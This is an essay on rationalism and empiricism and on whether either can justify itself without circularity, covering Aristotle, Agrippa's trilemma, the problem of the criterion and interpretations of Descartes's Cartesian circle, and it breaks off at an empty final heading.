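# Rationalism and Empiricism on How Knowledge Is Possible, and Whether Either Can Justify Itself Without Circularity

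## Reason, experience and the regress of reasons

In epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge, rationalism and empiricism are two families of views about what supports our beliefs about the world. Rationalists hold that reason alone can support some of these beliefs, while empiricists hold that only experience can. The dispute goes back to antiquity and continues today, partly because each side has difficulty justifying its own method. Anyone who recommends a method for telling good beliefs from bad ones can be asked why that method should be trusted. An answer that relies on the method itself looks circular, and an answer that relies on another method raises the same question about that one.

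### What the two sides disagree about

In philosophy, "justification" means whatever makes a belief reasonable to hold rather than a lucky guess. Some texts, including the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rationalism vs. Empiricism* (2004), call it "warrant". A justified belief can still be false. The encyclopedia's *A Priori Justification and Knowledge* gives the example of someone who pours two quarts of water into two quarts of carbon tetrachloride. That person has good reason to expect four quarts but gets less, because the molecules pack together.

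A belief has empirical justification when experience supports it, and a priori justification when its support does not depend on experience. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priori and A Posteriori* gives an example of each. A person has to look to find out whether it is raining, but not to see that if today is Tuesday then today is not Thursday. Everyone needs some experience to learn the word "Tuesday", but whether a belief is justified a priori depends on what supports it, not on how people come by it. Immanuel Kant, who gave this vocabulary its modern shape in the eighteenth century, already used it that way. According to the Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge, A Priori*, when he wrote of the source of knowledge, he meant the source of its justification.

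Kant also separated analytic from synthetic judgements. A judgement of the form "All A are B" is analytic if the subject already contains the predicate, as "bachelor" contains "unmarried", and synthetic if it does not. Later writers loosened this, so that an analytic truth is true by meaning alone and a synthetic truth is true partly because of how the world is. Moser (1998), in *A priori*, warns against confusing the a priori with the analytic, the necessary, the innate or the certain. The dispute is over whether a priori justification extends beyond analytic truths, so the definitions should leave that open.

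Rationalists hold that reason alone justifies some synthetic beliefs about the world. Moderate empiricists accept a priori justification only for analytic truths and leave everything else to experience. Radical empiricists, following the twentieth-century American philosopher W. V. Quine, hold that nothing has a priori justification, not even logic and mathematics. *A priori knowledge and justification, recent work on* (BonJour 2005) divides the positions this way. Laurence BonJour is the best-known recent defender of rationalism. In *In Defense of Pure Reason* (1997), he grants that moderate empiricism was close to unquestioned orthodoxy among English-speaking philosophers for much of the twentieth century, though he doubts that the name refers to any one specific view.

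Rationalists usually describe the work of reason as intuition plus deduction. In intuition, or rational insight, something seems true on reflection, without inference or sensation. Deduction then draws out what follows. For example, we intuit that three is prime and greater than two, and deduce that there is a prime number greater than two. Most empiricists have agreed that we can gain some knowledge this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Locke, David Hume and Thomas Reid all accepted that we can know by intuition how our own ideas relate to one another. They disagreed with the rationalists about whether intuition can also tell us about the world outside our minds.

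Whether a belief is justified is a separate question from whether it is innate, although the older dispute was partly about innateness. Some rationalists held that some knowledge or concepts are part of our nature and that experience at most triggers them. Evolution might have given humans an inborn belief that snakes are dangerous, but its being inborn would not make it reasonable. A child who learns at school that 7 + 5 = 12 may still have a priori justification for it once she sees why it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends using the labels "rationalist" and "empiricist" only for the debate about innateness. BonJour and the philosophers he argues with instead define the positions by justification. Defined that way, the positions raise the question of whether a method can support itself.

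Either way, the labels fit few historical authors neatly. Locke is the standard example of an empiricist because he spent the first book of his *Essay* attacking innate knowledge, but he also thought that intuition and deduction give us knowledge of God's existence, which is a rationalist claim by BonJour's definition. René Descartes, the standard rationalist, relied heavily on experience in his natural philosophy. A person can also consistently be a rationalist about mathematics and an empiricist about chemistry. The labels are therefore safer to apply to claims about a particular subject than to people.

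### Three beliefs, three explanations

Rationalists and empiricists agree that experience supports the belief that bread nourishes, since people have eaten bread and lived. They disagree about what supports the inference that the next loaf will nourish too, because no one has yet experienced that loaf. BonJour thinks that every inference beyond what we have observed ultimately rests on a priori principles, so empiricists who give up those principles are left with scepticism about nearly everything. A radical empiricist will reply that we also learn from experience which inferences from past to future to trust. But this reply relies on the kind of inference it defends, which leads to the problem of induction.

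A moderate empiricist can try to derive 7 + 5 = 12 from the meanings of the signs. Suppose that part of what "+" means is the rule a + (b + 1) = (a + b) + 1. Then 7 + 2 = (7 + 1) + 1 = 8 + 1 = 9, and three more steps of the same kind give 7 + 5 = 12. Kant would not have accepted this, since he held that the concept of the sum of 7 and 5 does not contain the concept of 12, and so counted the judgement as both synthetic and a priori. A rationalist of BonJour's kind says we see on reflection that 7 + 5 must equal 12. Radical empiricists hold that arithmetic belongs to our total theory of the world and shares the support that theory gets from observation.

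When two quarts and two quarts of liquid failed to make four quarts, chemists concluded that the liquids had contracted, not that two and two sometimes make less than four. A rationalist or a moderate empiricist will take this to show that arithmetic was never being tested. A radical empiricist will reply that we could in principle have changed the arithmetic, but that so many of our other beliefs are tied to it that changing it to explain one measurement would have been unreasonable. Both sides predict the chemists' response, so the case does not decide between them.

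The claim that nothing can be red and green all over at the same time is the hardest of the three for moderate empiricists. The usual test for an analytic truth, which goes back to the logician Gottlob Frege, is whether swapping synonyms turns it into a truth of logic. "All bachelors are unmarried" passes, because it becomes "All unmarried men are unmarried". But nobody has a definition of "red" that mentions green, so we can't make a similar swap in the claim about colors. Rationalists like the example because it seems certain, it seems to be about surfaces more than about words, and no one arrived at it by checking surfaces.

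Tim Crane's review of BonJour's *In Defense of Pure Reason* compares three explanations of how we know that nothing can be red and green all over at once. The rationalist says we just see that it is necessarily true. The moderate empiricist says we know it because we know certain truths about what "red" and "green" mean. The radical empiricist sees no real difference between these two explanations and wants to drop the distinction between a priori and empirical knowledge. (Quine pictured our knowledge as a pale grey fabric, black with fact and white with convention, with no wholly black or wholly white threads.) BonJour objects that nobody has explained how meaning produces justification, as the moderate empiricist claims. Crane asks in turn how insight produces it, about which BonJour says rather little.

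Crane seems to be right that neither explanation is better than the other. Both end in something a person knows without further support, the meanings of words in one case and a necessary fact about colours in the other. Is it all right for an explanation to end like that?

### Aristotle on proof that never ends

Aristotle takes up this question in *Posterior Analytics*, a treatise on scientific proof from the fourth century BC, when he discusses a dispute about demonstration. A demonstration is a deduction that gives us knowledge of its conclusion. Aristotle requires that its premises be true, that they explain the conclusion, and that we know them better than we know the conclusion. So anyone who demonstrates something must already know the premises, which raises the question of how they know them.

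Some people, Aristotle reports, had concluded that there is no scientific knowledge at all. Their reasoning goes as follows.

1. The only way to know something is to demonstrate it.
2. A demonstration gives knowledge only to someone who already knows its premises.
3. So the premises need demonstrations of their own, and so do the premises of those.
4. If this series never stops, nobody can get to the end of it, and nobody knows the conclusion.
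5. If it does stop, nobody has demonstrated the premises it stops at. By step 1, then, nobody knows them, and whatever follows from them holds only on the supposition that they are true.

This is the oldest surviving full statement of the regress problem. Others accepted step 1 but thought we can still demonstrate everything, because demonstrations can be circular.

Aristotle rejects both views. A circular proof, he argues, shows only that if a thing is so, then it is so, and he calls this "a simple way of proving anything". Mattey's lecture notes, *Foundationalism*, illustrate the point with an example from elsewhere in the treatise. The planets do not twinkle, and things that do not twinkle are near, so the planets are near. Suppose we then defend the claim that the planets do not twinkle by saying that they are near and that near things do not twinkle. If A is "the planets are near" and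 B is "the planets do not twinkle", we have argued that if A, then B, and that if B, then A. Together these give us only "if A, then A", which is true even if A is false. Adding more steps to the circle would make no difference.

He also argues that premises must come before their conclusion, and that the same thing cannot come both before and after another in the same sense. Circular proof also works only where two properties always go together, as nearness and not twinkling are supposed to here, and he thinks this is rare in actual proofs. The argument is a good one against anyone who thinks support runs in a line from premise to conclusion. Modern coherentists reject that view and hold that beliefs support one another as parts of a system, so the argument does not apply directly to them.

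Aristotle responds to those who despaired of knowledge by denying step 1, holding that we know some things without demonstration. He argues that we do have demonstrative knowledge, that it requires premises we know, and that the series of premises has to end somewhere. We must therefore know the premises at the end without being able to demonstrate them. Mattey points out that a sceptic can call this argument dogmatic, since it assumes the knowledge the sceptic denies. To answer this, Aristotle would need a separate reason to think that humans can grasp first principles.

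The last chapter of the treatise comes closest to one. Aristotle asks where our knowledge of first principles comes from. He argues that we cannot have it from birth, because then we would possess something more accurate than any demonstration without noticing. We cannot get it from nothing either, since all learning starts from something already known. So we must be born with some lesser capacity, which he identifies as sense perception, found in all animals. In some animals, perceptions persist as memories. Many memories of the same thing make up experience, and from experience a general concept settles in the soul, such as "man" rather than the individual Callias. He compares this to a rout in battle, when one soldier makes a stand and then another until the formation is restored. The process is induction, but the state of mind that grasps the principles at the end of it is *nous*, which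 G. R. G. Mure translates as "intuition".

So first principles arise from perception, and the intellect grasps them. Aristotle does not settle whether perception or the intellect justifies them, so he can be read as either an empiricist or a rationalist. He argues for intuition by elimination. Only scientific knowledge and intuition are always true, and scientific knowledge cannot reach the principles because it works by demonstration, which leaves intuition. This assumes that we do grasp the principles, and grasp them infallibly, and the sceptical party would have granted neither assumption. Aristotle also concedes that demonstration cannot be the source of demonstration. The starting points of proof come from another faculty, and he gives no proof that this faculty can be trusted.

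Aristotle's problem is somewhat narrower than the modern one. The term that Mure translates as "scientific knowledge", and another English version of the *Posterior Analytics* translates as "understanding", means a grasp of why a thing has to be so. Modern epistemologists ask about ordinary justified beliefs, allow support that falls short of proof, and do not insist that the stopping points be certain. This weakens one step of the argument, the claim that nobody can get through an infinite series. The claim is right if a person has to carry out all the proofs. But the American philosopher William Alston, whose 1976 version of the argument Mattey explains, asked what grounds a person has, whether or not the person ever recites them, and it is less obvious that nobody could have infinitely many grounds. Infinitists, who let reasons go on for ever, later used this gap.

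### Agrippa's five modes

The Greek sceptics turned these dead ends into a general method of argument. The fullest account is in *Outlines of Pyrrhonism* by Sextus Empiricus, a Pyrrhonian who probably lived in the second or third century AD. The Pyrrhonians trained themselves to find an equal argument against every argument, which led them to suspend judgement and so reach tranquillity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus* explains that while modern sceptics ask whether we can know things, the Pyrrhonians went further and asked whether it is rational to believe them.

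Sextus credits five "modes", or patterns of argument, to "the later Sceptics". A passage in Diogenes Laertius, an ancient biographer of philosophers, ascribes them to a man called Agrippa, and Hankinson (2005), in *Agrippa (c. 50 BCE–c. 150 CE)*, observes that this one mention is all that anybody knows of him. The mode of disagreement is that people, philosophers included, dispute the matter without end. The mode of relativity is that a thing appears as it does only to a particular observer in particular circumstances. Hankinson describes these two as the material of sceptical argument, and the other three as formal:

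- Regress: whatever someone offers as proof needs a further proof, and so on for ever.
- Hypothesis: the person stops and simply assumes something.
- Circularity: the proof needs support from the very thing it was meant to prove.

The formal modes work as a set because each blocks the way out of the others. A claim that rests on nothing is a bare hypothesis. If it rests on another claim, the same question arises about that one, so the person giving reasons must eventually stop, return to an earlier claim, or go on forever. Scholars disagree about exactly how all five modes fit together, and *The Systematic Use of the Five Modes* (2019) proposes reading them as the steps of a single algorithm.

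Sextus's example is the dispute between trusting the senses and trusting thought. Some people, he says, hold that only objects of sense are true, some that only objects of thought are, and some that a few of each are. If no one can settle this dispute, he thinks we should suspend judgement. If we try to settle it by supporting one object of sense with another, the second needs support too, because people dispute the whole class, and a regress begins. If we use an object of thought instead, that also needs support, because people dispute those too. Supporting it with further objects of thought starts another regress, and supporting it with objects of sense is circular, because we would be using thought to support the senses and the senses to support thought. Sextus argues that the same problems arise if we start from objects of thought.

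The remaining option is to assume something without proof, and Sextus raises several objections to it. An opponent may assume the opposite with just as much right. If the assumption is true, assuming it instead of proving it only makes it suspect, and if it is false, whatever rests on it is unsound. And if assuming something were enough to establish it, one could simply assume the conclusion.

These answers are strong against someone who is merely assuming a first principle, but Aristotle would say that he grasps his principles rather than assuming them. Hankinson points out on his behalf that he knew of the difficulty and saw that basic propositions have to be more than assumptions. However, two people may each be convinced that they have grasped a principle when their principles conflict, and a mistaken grasp can feel just like a real one. The force of this objection depends largely on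 whether a justified belief needs a mark that its holder can recognise, or whether it is enough that the holder got it in a good way. Reliabilists take the latter view, since they hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it.

The choice between regress, hypothesis and circle is called Agrippa's trilemma and, since 1968, also the Münchhausen trilemma. The German philosopher Hans Albert coined the later name after Baron Münchhausen, who pulls himself out of a mire in the tall tales about him. In *Hans Albert, Münchhausenovo trilema a bootstrapová racionalita*, Havlík (2025) describes it as Albert's reformulation of a fundamental problem of traditional epistemology. According to an entry on the trilemma at EPFL, the Swiss technical university in Lausanne, Albert was alluding to a similar three-way choice in the work of Karl Popper. Popper advised accepting that there is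 no solution and continuing to guess and criticise.

### The problem of the criterion

Sextus has a related puzzle in the second book of the *Outlines*, where he uses it in the debate between the Stoics and the sceptics of Plato's Academy. To tell true beliefs from false ones we need a criterion. But people disagree about the right criterion as well, and to pick it out we would already need to know some of the true beliefs that it is supposed to certify. The ancient name for this is the *diallelus*, or wheel. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* it appears as a pair of claims about any source of belief, such as eyesight or memory:

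1. We can know that a belief from the source is true only if we first know that the source is reliable.
2. We can know that the source is reliable only if we first know that some beliefs from it are true.

If both claims hold, nobody knows anything by means of any source. Checking one source against another does not help, because claim 1 applies to the other source too, and we have only finitely many sources. This conclusion depends mostly on the word "first". Without it, we might gain the two kinds of knowledge together, or form the beliefs before we know anything about the source. Small children seem to know what they see without having any opinion about whether eyesight is reliable, which counts against claim 1.

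The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm revived the problem of the criterion, or "the wheel", in 1973, and he thought there were only three responses to it. What he called a "methodist" starts with a criterion and uses it to sort beliefs. A "particularist" starts with beliefs that plainly count as knowledge and looks for a criterion that fits them. A sceptic denies that we can start with either. Lemos (2005), in *Epistemology, Circularity in*, notes that Chisholm classed the empiricism of Locke and Hume as methodism, because they began with a general rule about experience and used it to decide what we know. Chisholm thought that this rule was arbitrary and that it would leave us knowing nothing about the external world, other minds, the past or the future.

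Chisholm was a particularist because, he said, "we do know many things, after all". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* points out that this restates the particularist's assumption without defending it. But Chisholm held that the problem has no solution and that everyone who responds to it begs the question, including the sceptic, who assumes that neither of the problem's two questions can be answered independently of the other. Robert Amico objected that this leaves no reason to prefer particularism, and Chisholm answered that only particularists reach a reasonable account of knowledge. That may be a reason to work in the particularist's way, but it is hardly evidence that the particularist's starting points are true.

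### Three kinds of circle, and four things "grounding itself" could mean

One kind of circular argument is premise-circular, meaning that its conclusion is also one of its premises. Lemos gives the form "p; q; r; therefore p". Such an argument is useless, since anyone who already has justification for p doesn't need it, and anyone who lacks justification for p gets none from it.

An argument is rule-circular if it defends a rule of inference by using that rule. *Modus ponens*, for example, is the rule that allows us to infer "B" from "if A then B" and "A". Suppose someone defends it as follows. If "if A then B" is false whenever A is true and B is false, then modus ponens never leads from truths to a falsehood. "If A then B" is false in that case. Therefore, modus ponens never leads from truths to a falsehood. The conclusion is not among the premises, but the argument uses modus ponens to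 reach it.

An argument is epistemically circular, in Alston's phrase, if it defends the reliability of a source with premises that come from that source. In the eighteenth century, Thomas Reid compared this to finding out whether a man is honest by asking him. Lemos stresses that such an argument does not have the defect of "p; therefore p". "He says that he is honest" is a different sentence from "He is honest", and a person could know the first without knowing the second. The fault in the procedure, if there is one, therefore needs a longer explanation. Critics have accused Descartes of this kind of circularity in his attempt to prove that we can trust reason.

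The demand that a method "ground itself" is also ambiguous, and people on both sides of the dispute have slipped from one meaning to another. For example, the method might be to believe whatever is written in an almanac.

- Not defeating itself. The method must not count as unjustified, or false, by its own standard. An almanac that contained the line "believe nothing you read in almanacs" would fail here.
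- Approving itself. The method must count as justified by its own standard. An almanac with "everything in this book is true" on the last page does this. Most almanacs have no such line, so they neither approve of themselves nor defeat themselves.
- Supporting itself by a circular argument. Somebody compares the almanac's forecasts with the almanac's own tables of past weather, finds that they agree, and concludes that it is reliable. This is more than self-approval, because the forecasts and the tables might have disagreed. It is still epistemically circular.
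- Proving its reliability from independent premises. Somebody compares the forecasts with the sky.

The Pyrrhonians knew that their position failed the test of not defeating itself, but this did not trouble them. They granted that their own formulas, such as "I determine nothing", are subject to the doubt they express. Sextus compares the formulas to purgative drugs, which flush themselves out of the body along with everything else. He can accept this because he does not assert the formulas as true and only reports how things strike him at the time. A rationalist or an empiricist who puts forward a theory of justification as true, or as reasonable to believe, cannot give this reply.

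A method's approval of itself is not enough to make it trustworthy, since any almanac can vouch for itself on its last page. Independent proof would be enough, and a reader can easily get it for an almanac by checking its predictions against the sky. It is unclear what could provide such a check on sense perception as a whole, or on reasoning as a whole. Using either to check the other leads to Sextus's circle, in which each relies on the other for support. Alston concluded that no independent proof is available for our basic sources of belief, including perception, memory, introspection and reason.

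If he is right, neither rationalists nor empiricists can fairly demand such a proof from the other side. Rationalists sometimes argue that experience cannot be the only source of justification, since nobody could then justify the principles of empirical reasoning without circularity. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *What Place for the A Priori?*, Shane Oakley and Michael Devitt, two contributors to the book under review, reply that if this argument is good, it also applies to a priori reasoning. To gain an advantage from circularity, one side has to show that the other fails a test that its own position passes. The remaining tests are whether a position defeats itself, whether it approves itself, and how good its circular arguments are.

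## Descartes's attempt to prove that reason can be trusted

Aristotle gave no proof that we can trust the faculty that grasps first principles. René Descartes tried to give one in *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641). He wrote it in the first person and meant each reader to take the place of the narrator, whom commentators call the meditator. The meditator sets aside every belief he can find any reason to doubt, then uses reason to prove that whatever he understands clearly enough is true. Descartes circulated the work before publication and printed other philosophers' objections with his replies. One objector, the theologian Antoine Arnauld, asked how Descartes avoids reasoning in a circle.

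### Why the foundations had to be certain

In a letter of 1640 Descartes distinguished mere conviction, which some reason might still lead us to doubt, from *scientia* (often translated "perfect knowledge"), which rests on a reason so strong that no stronger reason can ever shake it. He wanted foundations this secure because he had seen obvious beliefs turn out false. The earth seems to stand still, for example, but the new physics implied that it moves. He also blamed mistakes in the sciences on people who accept obscure matters as first principles too early, which spreads the error to whatever they build on them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes’ Epistemology* (1997), he compared the remedy to tipping out a basket of apples, some of which may be rotten, and putting back only the sound ones.

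Descartes thought geometers could skip this step because their axioms agree with the senses and everyone readily accepts them. The first principles of metaphysics conflict with opinions we have held since childhood, so people dispute them. Agrippa used disputes of this kind in his modes. Descartes accepted that a foundation therefore needs a mark that its holder can recognise, and he proposed that this mark is that the foundation cannot be doubted.

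Descartes applied this standard only to theory. In ordinary life we often have to act on what is merely probable, and he said that someone who starved because he was not certain his food wasn't poisoned would rightly count as insane.

### The deceiver and the thinking self

The doubts in the *Meditations* get stronger by stages. The meditator has had dreams that seemed exactly like waking, so he cannot be certain that he is awake now, or really holding a piece of paper. But two and three make five whether he is awake or asleep. To doubt that as well, he supposes that an all-powerful creator made him so that he goes wrong every time he adds two and three. Descartes argues that atheists do not escape this doubt, because the less powerful the cause of their existence, the more likely they are to be defective enough to be wrong all the time.

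The possibility that a powerful creator made him prone to error gives the meditator a reason to distrust the mind that does the adding, though not a reason against any particular sum, much as a fault in a calculator would be a reason to distrust every result it displays. He cannot doubt a sum while he attends to it, but when he thinks about his creator's power, he has to admit that he might be wrong about even the most evident things. Descartes calls this doubt slight and "metaphysical", but his standard does not allow even a slight doubt.

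The deceiver cannot trick the meditator into falsely believing that he exists, because a deceiver must have somebody to deceive. Elsewhere Descartes writes "I am thinking, therefore I am", and philosophers call this argument the cogito, from the Latin *cogito, ergo sum*. The argument works only in the first person and the present tense, and only with thinking. "I am walking, therefore I am" fails, since I may only be dreaming that I have legs, but "I seem to be walking, therefore I am" works. Bertrand Russell objected that Descartes was entitled only to "there are thoughts", with no "I". A defender can reply that a pain is felt from a point of view, and that I feel it as mine before I have any theory of what I am.

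Commentators disagree about whether the cogito is an inference or something we simply see to be true. Elliot Samuel Paul, in *Descartes's Method for Achieving Knowledge*, argues that it is both, because its single step is short enough to take in all at once. If he is right, the meditator relies on reasoning from the start, so the general doubt about reasoning affects the cogito too.

The meditator next asks what makes him so certain that he is a thinking thing, and he finds only that he perceives it clearly and distinctly. That would not be enough if something he perceived this way could be false. So he seems able to lay down the general rule that whatever he clearly and distinctly perceives is true, which commentators call the truth rule. Descartes defines a perception as clear when it is present and open to an attentive mind, and distinct when it is also sharply separated from everything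 unclear.

Those definitions don't help much, but Paul, in *Descartes's Clarity First Epistemology*, offers a simple reading in which clarity is the appearance of truth and distinctness is perfect clarity. His example is the claim that 1, 2 and 3 have the same sum and product. You may have no opinion about it until you notice that both are six, and then it strikes you as true. On this reading, a clear and distinct perception is the best possible kind of intuition.

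A single certainty is poor evidence for a general rule, and Descartes does not treat it as proof of one. Two paragraphs later he brings the deceiver back and writes that he must find out whether there is a God and whether God can be a deceiver. Until he knows this, he says, it seems he can never be quite certain of anything else.

### From God back to the rule

The Third Meditation argues for God's existence from the meditator's idea of God. A cause must have at least as much reality as its effect. The meditator is finite and imperfect, as his doubting shows, so he could not have produced the idea of an infinite and perfect being. Only such a being could have produced it. A perfect being cannot be a deceiver, because deception always comes from some defect.

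This does not yet give the rule, because the meditator still makes mistakes, and he must explain why a good God who would not let him be wrong all the time lets him be wrong some of the time. In the Fourth Meditation, Descartes answers that the will reaches further than the intellect. We can assent to things we do not clearly understand, and any resulting error is our own fault. But we cannot help assenting to what we clearly and distinctly perceive, so an error there would be God's fault. Ragland and Fulmer, in *The Fourth Meditation and Cartesian Circles*, set out the proof roughly as follows.

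1. God cannot will to deceive.
2. My faculty of judgement comes from God.
3. So God guarantees that when I use this faculty correctly, I reach the truth.
4. When I assent to what I clearly and distinctly perceive, I use it correctly.
5. So when I assent to what I clearly and distinctly perceive, I reach the truth.

Michael Della Rocca, a Descartes scholar, suspects that step 4 contains a small circle. If it is correct to assent only to clear and distinct perceptions because only they are guaranteed to be true, the proof assumes its conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the meditator assents only to these because he resolved at the start to withhold assent from anything doubtful, and they are the only perceptions he cannot doubt while he has them. Paul's version of the proof also avoids the problem. Its premise is that God would be a deceiver if God gave us false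 perceptions that we could have no reason to doubt. This premise is about what a good creator would do and does not assume that the perceptions are true.

### Arnauld's objection

Arnauld's difficulty concerns the larger route from clear perceptions to God and back again. According to Descartes, only God's existence assures us that our clear and distinct perceptions are true. Yet our only assurance of God's existence is a clear and distinct perception of it. In steps:

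1. I can be certain that whatever I clearly and distinctly perceive is true only if I am first certain that God exists and is no deceiver.
2. I can be certain that God exists and is no deceiver only if I am first certain that whatever I clearly and distinctly perceive is true.
3. So I can be certain of neither.

James Van Cleve (1979), in *Foundationalism, epistemic principles, and the cartesian circle*, observes that the Cartesian circle in its general form is the problem of the criterion, and so a difficulty for every theory of knowledge. Both problems arise from requiring that one thing be known before another.

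Descartes did not use the truth rule as a premise in his proof of that rule, though students often learn that he did. According to Paul, specialists are unanimous about this. The proof of God starts from particular claims, such as the principle about causes, and never mentions the rule, so the argument is not premise-circular. But *Epistemology, Circularity in* points out that the only support for these premises is that Descartes clearly and distinctly perceives them. That makes the argument epistemically circular, and Thomas Reid complained that it is like asking a man whether he is honest.

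The Second Objections raised a problem before Arnauld did, with the example of an atheist who clearly understands that the angles of a triangle equal two right angles. If certainty depends on God, how can the atheist know this? Descartes grants that the atheist is clearly aware of it, and calls this awareness *cognitio*. But he denies that it is *scientia*, because the atheist has no way to dismiss the doubt about a deceiver, whether or not that doubt ever occurs to him.

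In his reply to Arnauld (printed with the objection in Fordham University's *The Cartesian Circle*), Descartes distinguishes what we are now perceiving clearly from what we remember having perceived clearly. At first we are sure that God exists because we are attending to the proof. Afterwards, we can be sure that something is true if we remember perceiving it clearly, but only if we know that God exists and is no deceiver.

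### Does God guarantee only what we remember?

Taken at face value, that reply means that I need God's guarantee only once I no longer have a proof in mind and just remember having followed it. Arnauld's step 2 is then false, because I can be certain that God exists while I attend to the proof, before I have the general rule. This reading fits Descartes's words, and it suits mathematics, where nobody can keep every proof in mind at once.

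Some interpreters went further and took God to guarantee that our memories are accurate. This does not fit the Fifth Meditation, where the meditator correctly remembers that he clearly perceived the theorem about triangles but still comes to doubt it. He worries that his clearest perceptions might be false, not that he has misremembered them, so a perfect memory would not help him.

A second difficulty affects every version of the memory reading, as Paul illustrates with an example. On Monday you prove the theorem about triangles and cannot doubt it. On Tuesday you remember proving it, but it occurs to you that a deceiving God might have made even your clearest perceptions false. On Wednesday you work through the Fourth Meditation and prove the truth rule. On Thursday you remember proving the rule, but the thought of a deceiving God now makes you doubt it too, because your proof that God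 guarantees remembered proofs is itself only remembered.

### Certain now, doubtful later

Many scholars now read Descartes's remarks about memory as part of a larger account. On this reading, the meditator accepts each premise of his proof of God because he cannot doubt it while he sees it clearly, not because he already trusts clear perceptions in general. Once he stops attending to the premises, the possibility of a deceiver lets him doubt such perceptions in general, and the proof is supposed to remove that doubt.

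The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this an "unbounded doubt" interpretation, because the general doubt reaches everything. On the rival "bounded doubt" interpretation, the deceiver never threatens some special truths, including the cogito and the premises about God. But Descartes lists "two and three make five" among the things the deceiver makes doubtful, and it is hard to see why a premise about how much reality causes contain should be safer.

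Ragland and Fulmer report four accounts, from the historian Gary Hatfield, of what Descartes wanted his proof to achieve. He may have wanted only to extend psychological certainty to things we no longer clearly perceive, or to show that there are no reasonable grounds for doubt. He may also have presumed that our best thinking reaches the truth unless something counts against it, so that removing the doubt leaves the presumption standing. In the fourth account, which Hatfield calls "strong validation", reason is suspect until it is proved reliable. Hatfield argues that only strong validation is viciously circular, because the proof would have to rely on reason alone while reason's reliability was still in question.

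Hatfield also takes the Fourth Meditation as evidence for strong validation. He argues that the meditator has already shown that God is no deceiver, so a further proof that clear perceptions are true seems to do more than remove a doubt. Ragland and Fulmer disagree, and I think they are right. A deceiving God would be a creator who makes the truth rule false. To show that no such God is possible, Descartes has to show that the rule follows from God's nature, so proving the rule is part of removing the doubt.

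Harry Frankfurt concluded from this kind of reading in 1970 that Descartes shows only that reason, used properly, gives us no grounds for distrusting reason, but does not show that its results match the world. A passage in the Second Replies seems to support this interpretation. Descartes asks there why it should bother us if something we are unshakably convinced of appears false to God or an angel, when we have no suspicion of this "absolute falsity." But Descartes also defined truth as the agreement of thought with its object, and Frankfurt later withdrew the claim that Descartes meant only coherence by truth. Still, Frankfurt's first description is a fair account of what the proof could establish if all its steps were good. It would show that the proper use of reason supports trusting reason and does not undermine that trust.

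Paul's Thursday example raises a further problem. Michael Ayers asked what a brief victory over scepticism is worth if the conclusion is open to the old doubt as soon as we stop attending to the proof. Lex Newman and Alan Nelson proposed an answer in 1999, which Paul develops. They point out that Descartes treats God's existence as the most self-evident thing in the Fifth Meditation, and adds in the Second Replies that with practice people can see it as directly as they see that two is an even number. The argument from God's goodness to the truth rule is short enough to grasp all at once. So, on their account, whenever a practised meditator thinks of a deceiver, he immediately sees that no deceiver can exist, and does not begin to doubt.

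This explains why Descartes claims success at the end of the Fifth Meditation rather than the Fourth. It also makes the result depend on an insight that many people do not have. The result is no help to someone who reflects on the idea of God and does not find God's existence as obvious as the fact that two is even. Descartes would say that preconceived opinions keep such a person from seeing it, but someone with the opposite conviction could say the same about him.

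### Van Cleve's distinction

Van Cleve's solution does not depend on how long the certainty lasts. He separates two claims that are easy to run together:

- (A) For any proposition, if I clearly and distinctly perceive it, I am certain of it.
- (B) I am certain that, for any proposition, if I clearly and distinctly perceive it, it is true.

According to (A), clearly perceiving a particular proposition makes me certain of that proposition. According to (B), I am certain of a general rule. (A) can be true of someone when (B) is not, since that person may never have thought about the rule. If (A) is true, the meditator can become certain of the premises about God by clearly perceiving them, then become certain that God exists, and then derive the rule, which makes (B) true of him too. Arnauld's step 2 is therefore false, because the meditator can be certain that God exists by clearly perceiving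 the proof, before he is certain of the rule.

Descartes's own vocabulary fits this fairly well. Paul argues that *cognitio* has no higher-order requirements, so a person can have it without knowing that his perception is clear or knowing the rule that clear perceptions are true. *Scientia* does require knowing the rule. The meditator can therefore start with *cognitio* of the premises, reach *cognitio* of the rule, and end with *scientia* of everything he has proved, without relying at any step on knowledge he does not yet have.

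Van Cleve's distinction shows that if clear perception makes us certain, we can use it to learn that it is reliable, but it does not show that (A) is true. This is still a gain, since Arnauld's objection was supposed to rule out learning this even for someone whose clear perceptions are perfectly good. A person who already doubts clear perception gains less, because he will not grant that his clear perception of the causal principle makes him certain of it, and so he cannot start the argument.

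### What the scholars favour, and what the sceptic can still say

Descartes scholars largely agree that he did not commit the crude circle, but they disagree about how he avoids it. Recent work leans towards some version of the view that clear perceptions are certain while we have them and that knowledge of God makes this certainty stable. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article, revised in 2023, gives this view its fullest defence, and Paul's forthcoming entries adopt it. The older reading, that God guarantees only memory, is now held mainly as part of this view. In *Squaring the Circle in Descartes' Meditations*, Stephen Wagner instead takes Descartes to have aimed at strong validation, and accepts that this raises the circle in its most difficult form.

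Another dispute concerns why the meditator cannot doubt what he clearly perceives. If his mind just forces him to assent, a pill could produce the same certainty, and that certainty would not show whether the belief is reasonable. Paul (2024), in *The Rational Force of Clarity*, argues that Descartes rejected this view. On Paul's reading, clear perception gives a perfect reason for assent, one that leaves no room for a reason to doubt, and we cannot doubt because we see that reason. This makes Descartes's position much stronger, but a sceptic will ask whether a deceived mind would also seem to itself to have perfect reasons.

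None of these readings supplies a proof that would satisfy someone who doubts reason itself. Every step of the argument is a piece of reasoning, so a person who won't accept any reasoning until it has been shown to be reliable won't accept the argument. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the general point that if you have a reason to think a source is unreliable, you cannot remove that reason by relying on the source.

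The sceptic can use the deceiver argument without vouching for it, much as the Pyrrhonians used their purgative formulas, even though the argument is itself a piece of reasoning. Descartes could not object to this, because he held that a reason can be strong enough to compel us to doubt even if it is itself doubtful. His whole method depends on this principle, since he never believed in the deceiver. But the sceptic can't claim to have shown that reason is unreliable. A person who finds the deceiver argument worrying has to use reason to assess it, and that assessment can favour reason without inconsistency. Descartes's strategy makes sense for this person if the proofs of God are sound, which few philosophers today believe.

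### Rationalism without certainty

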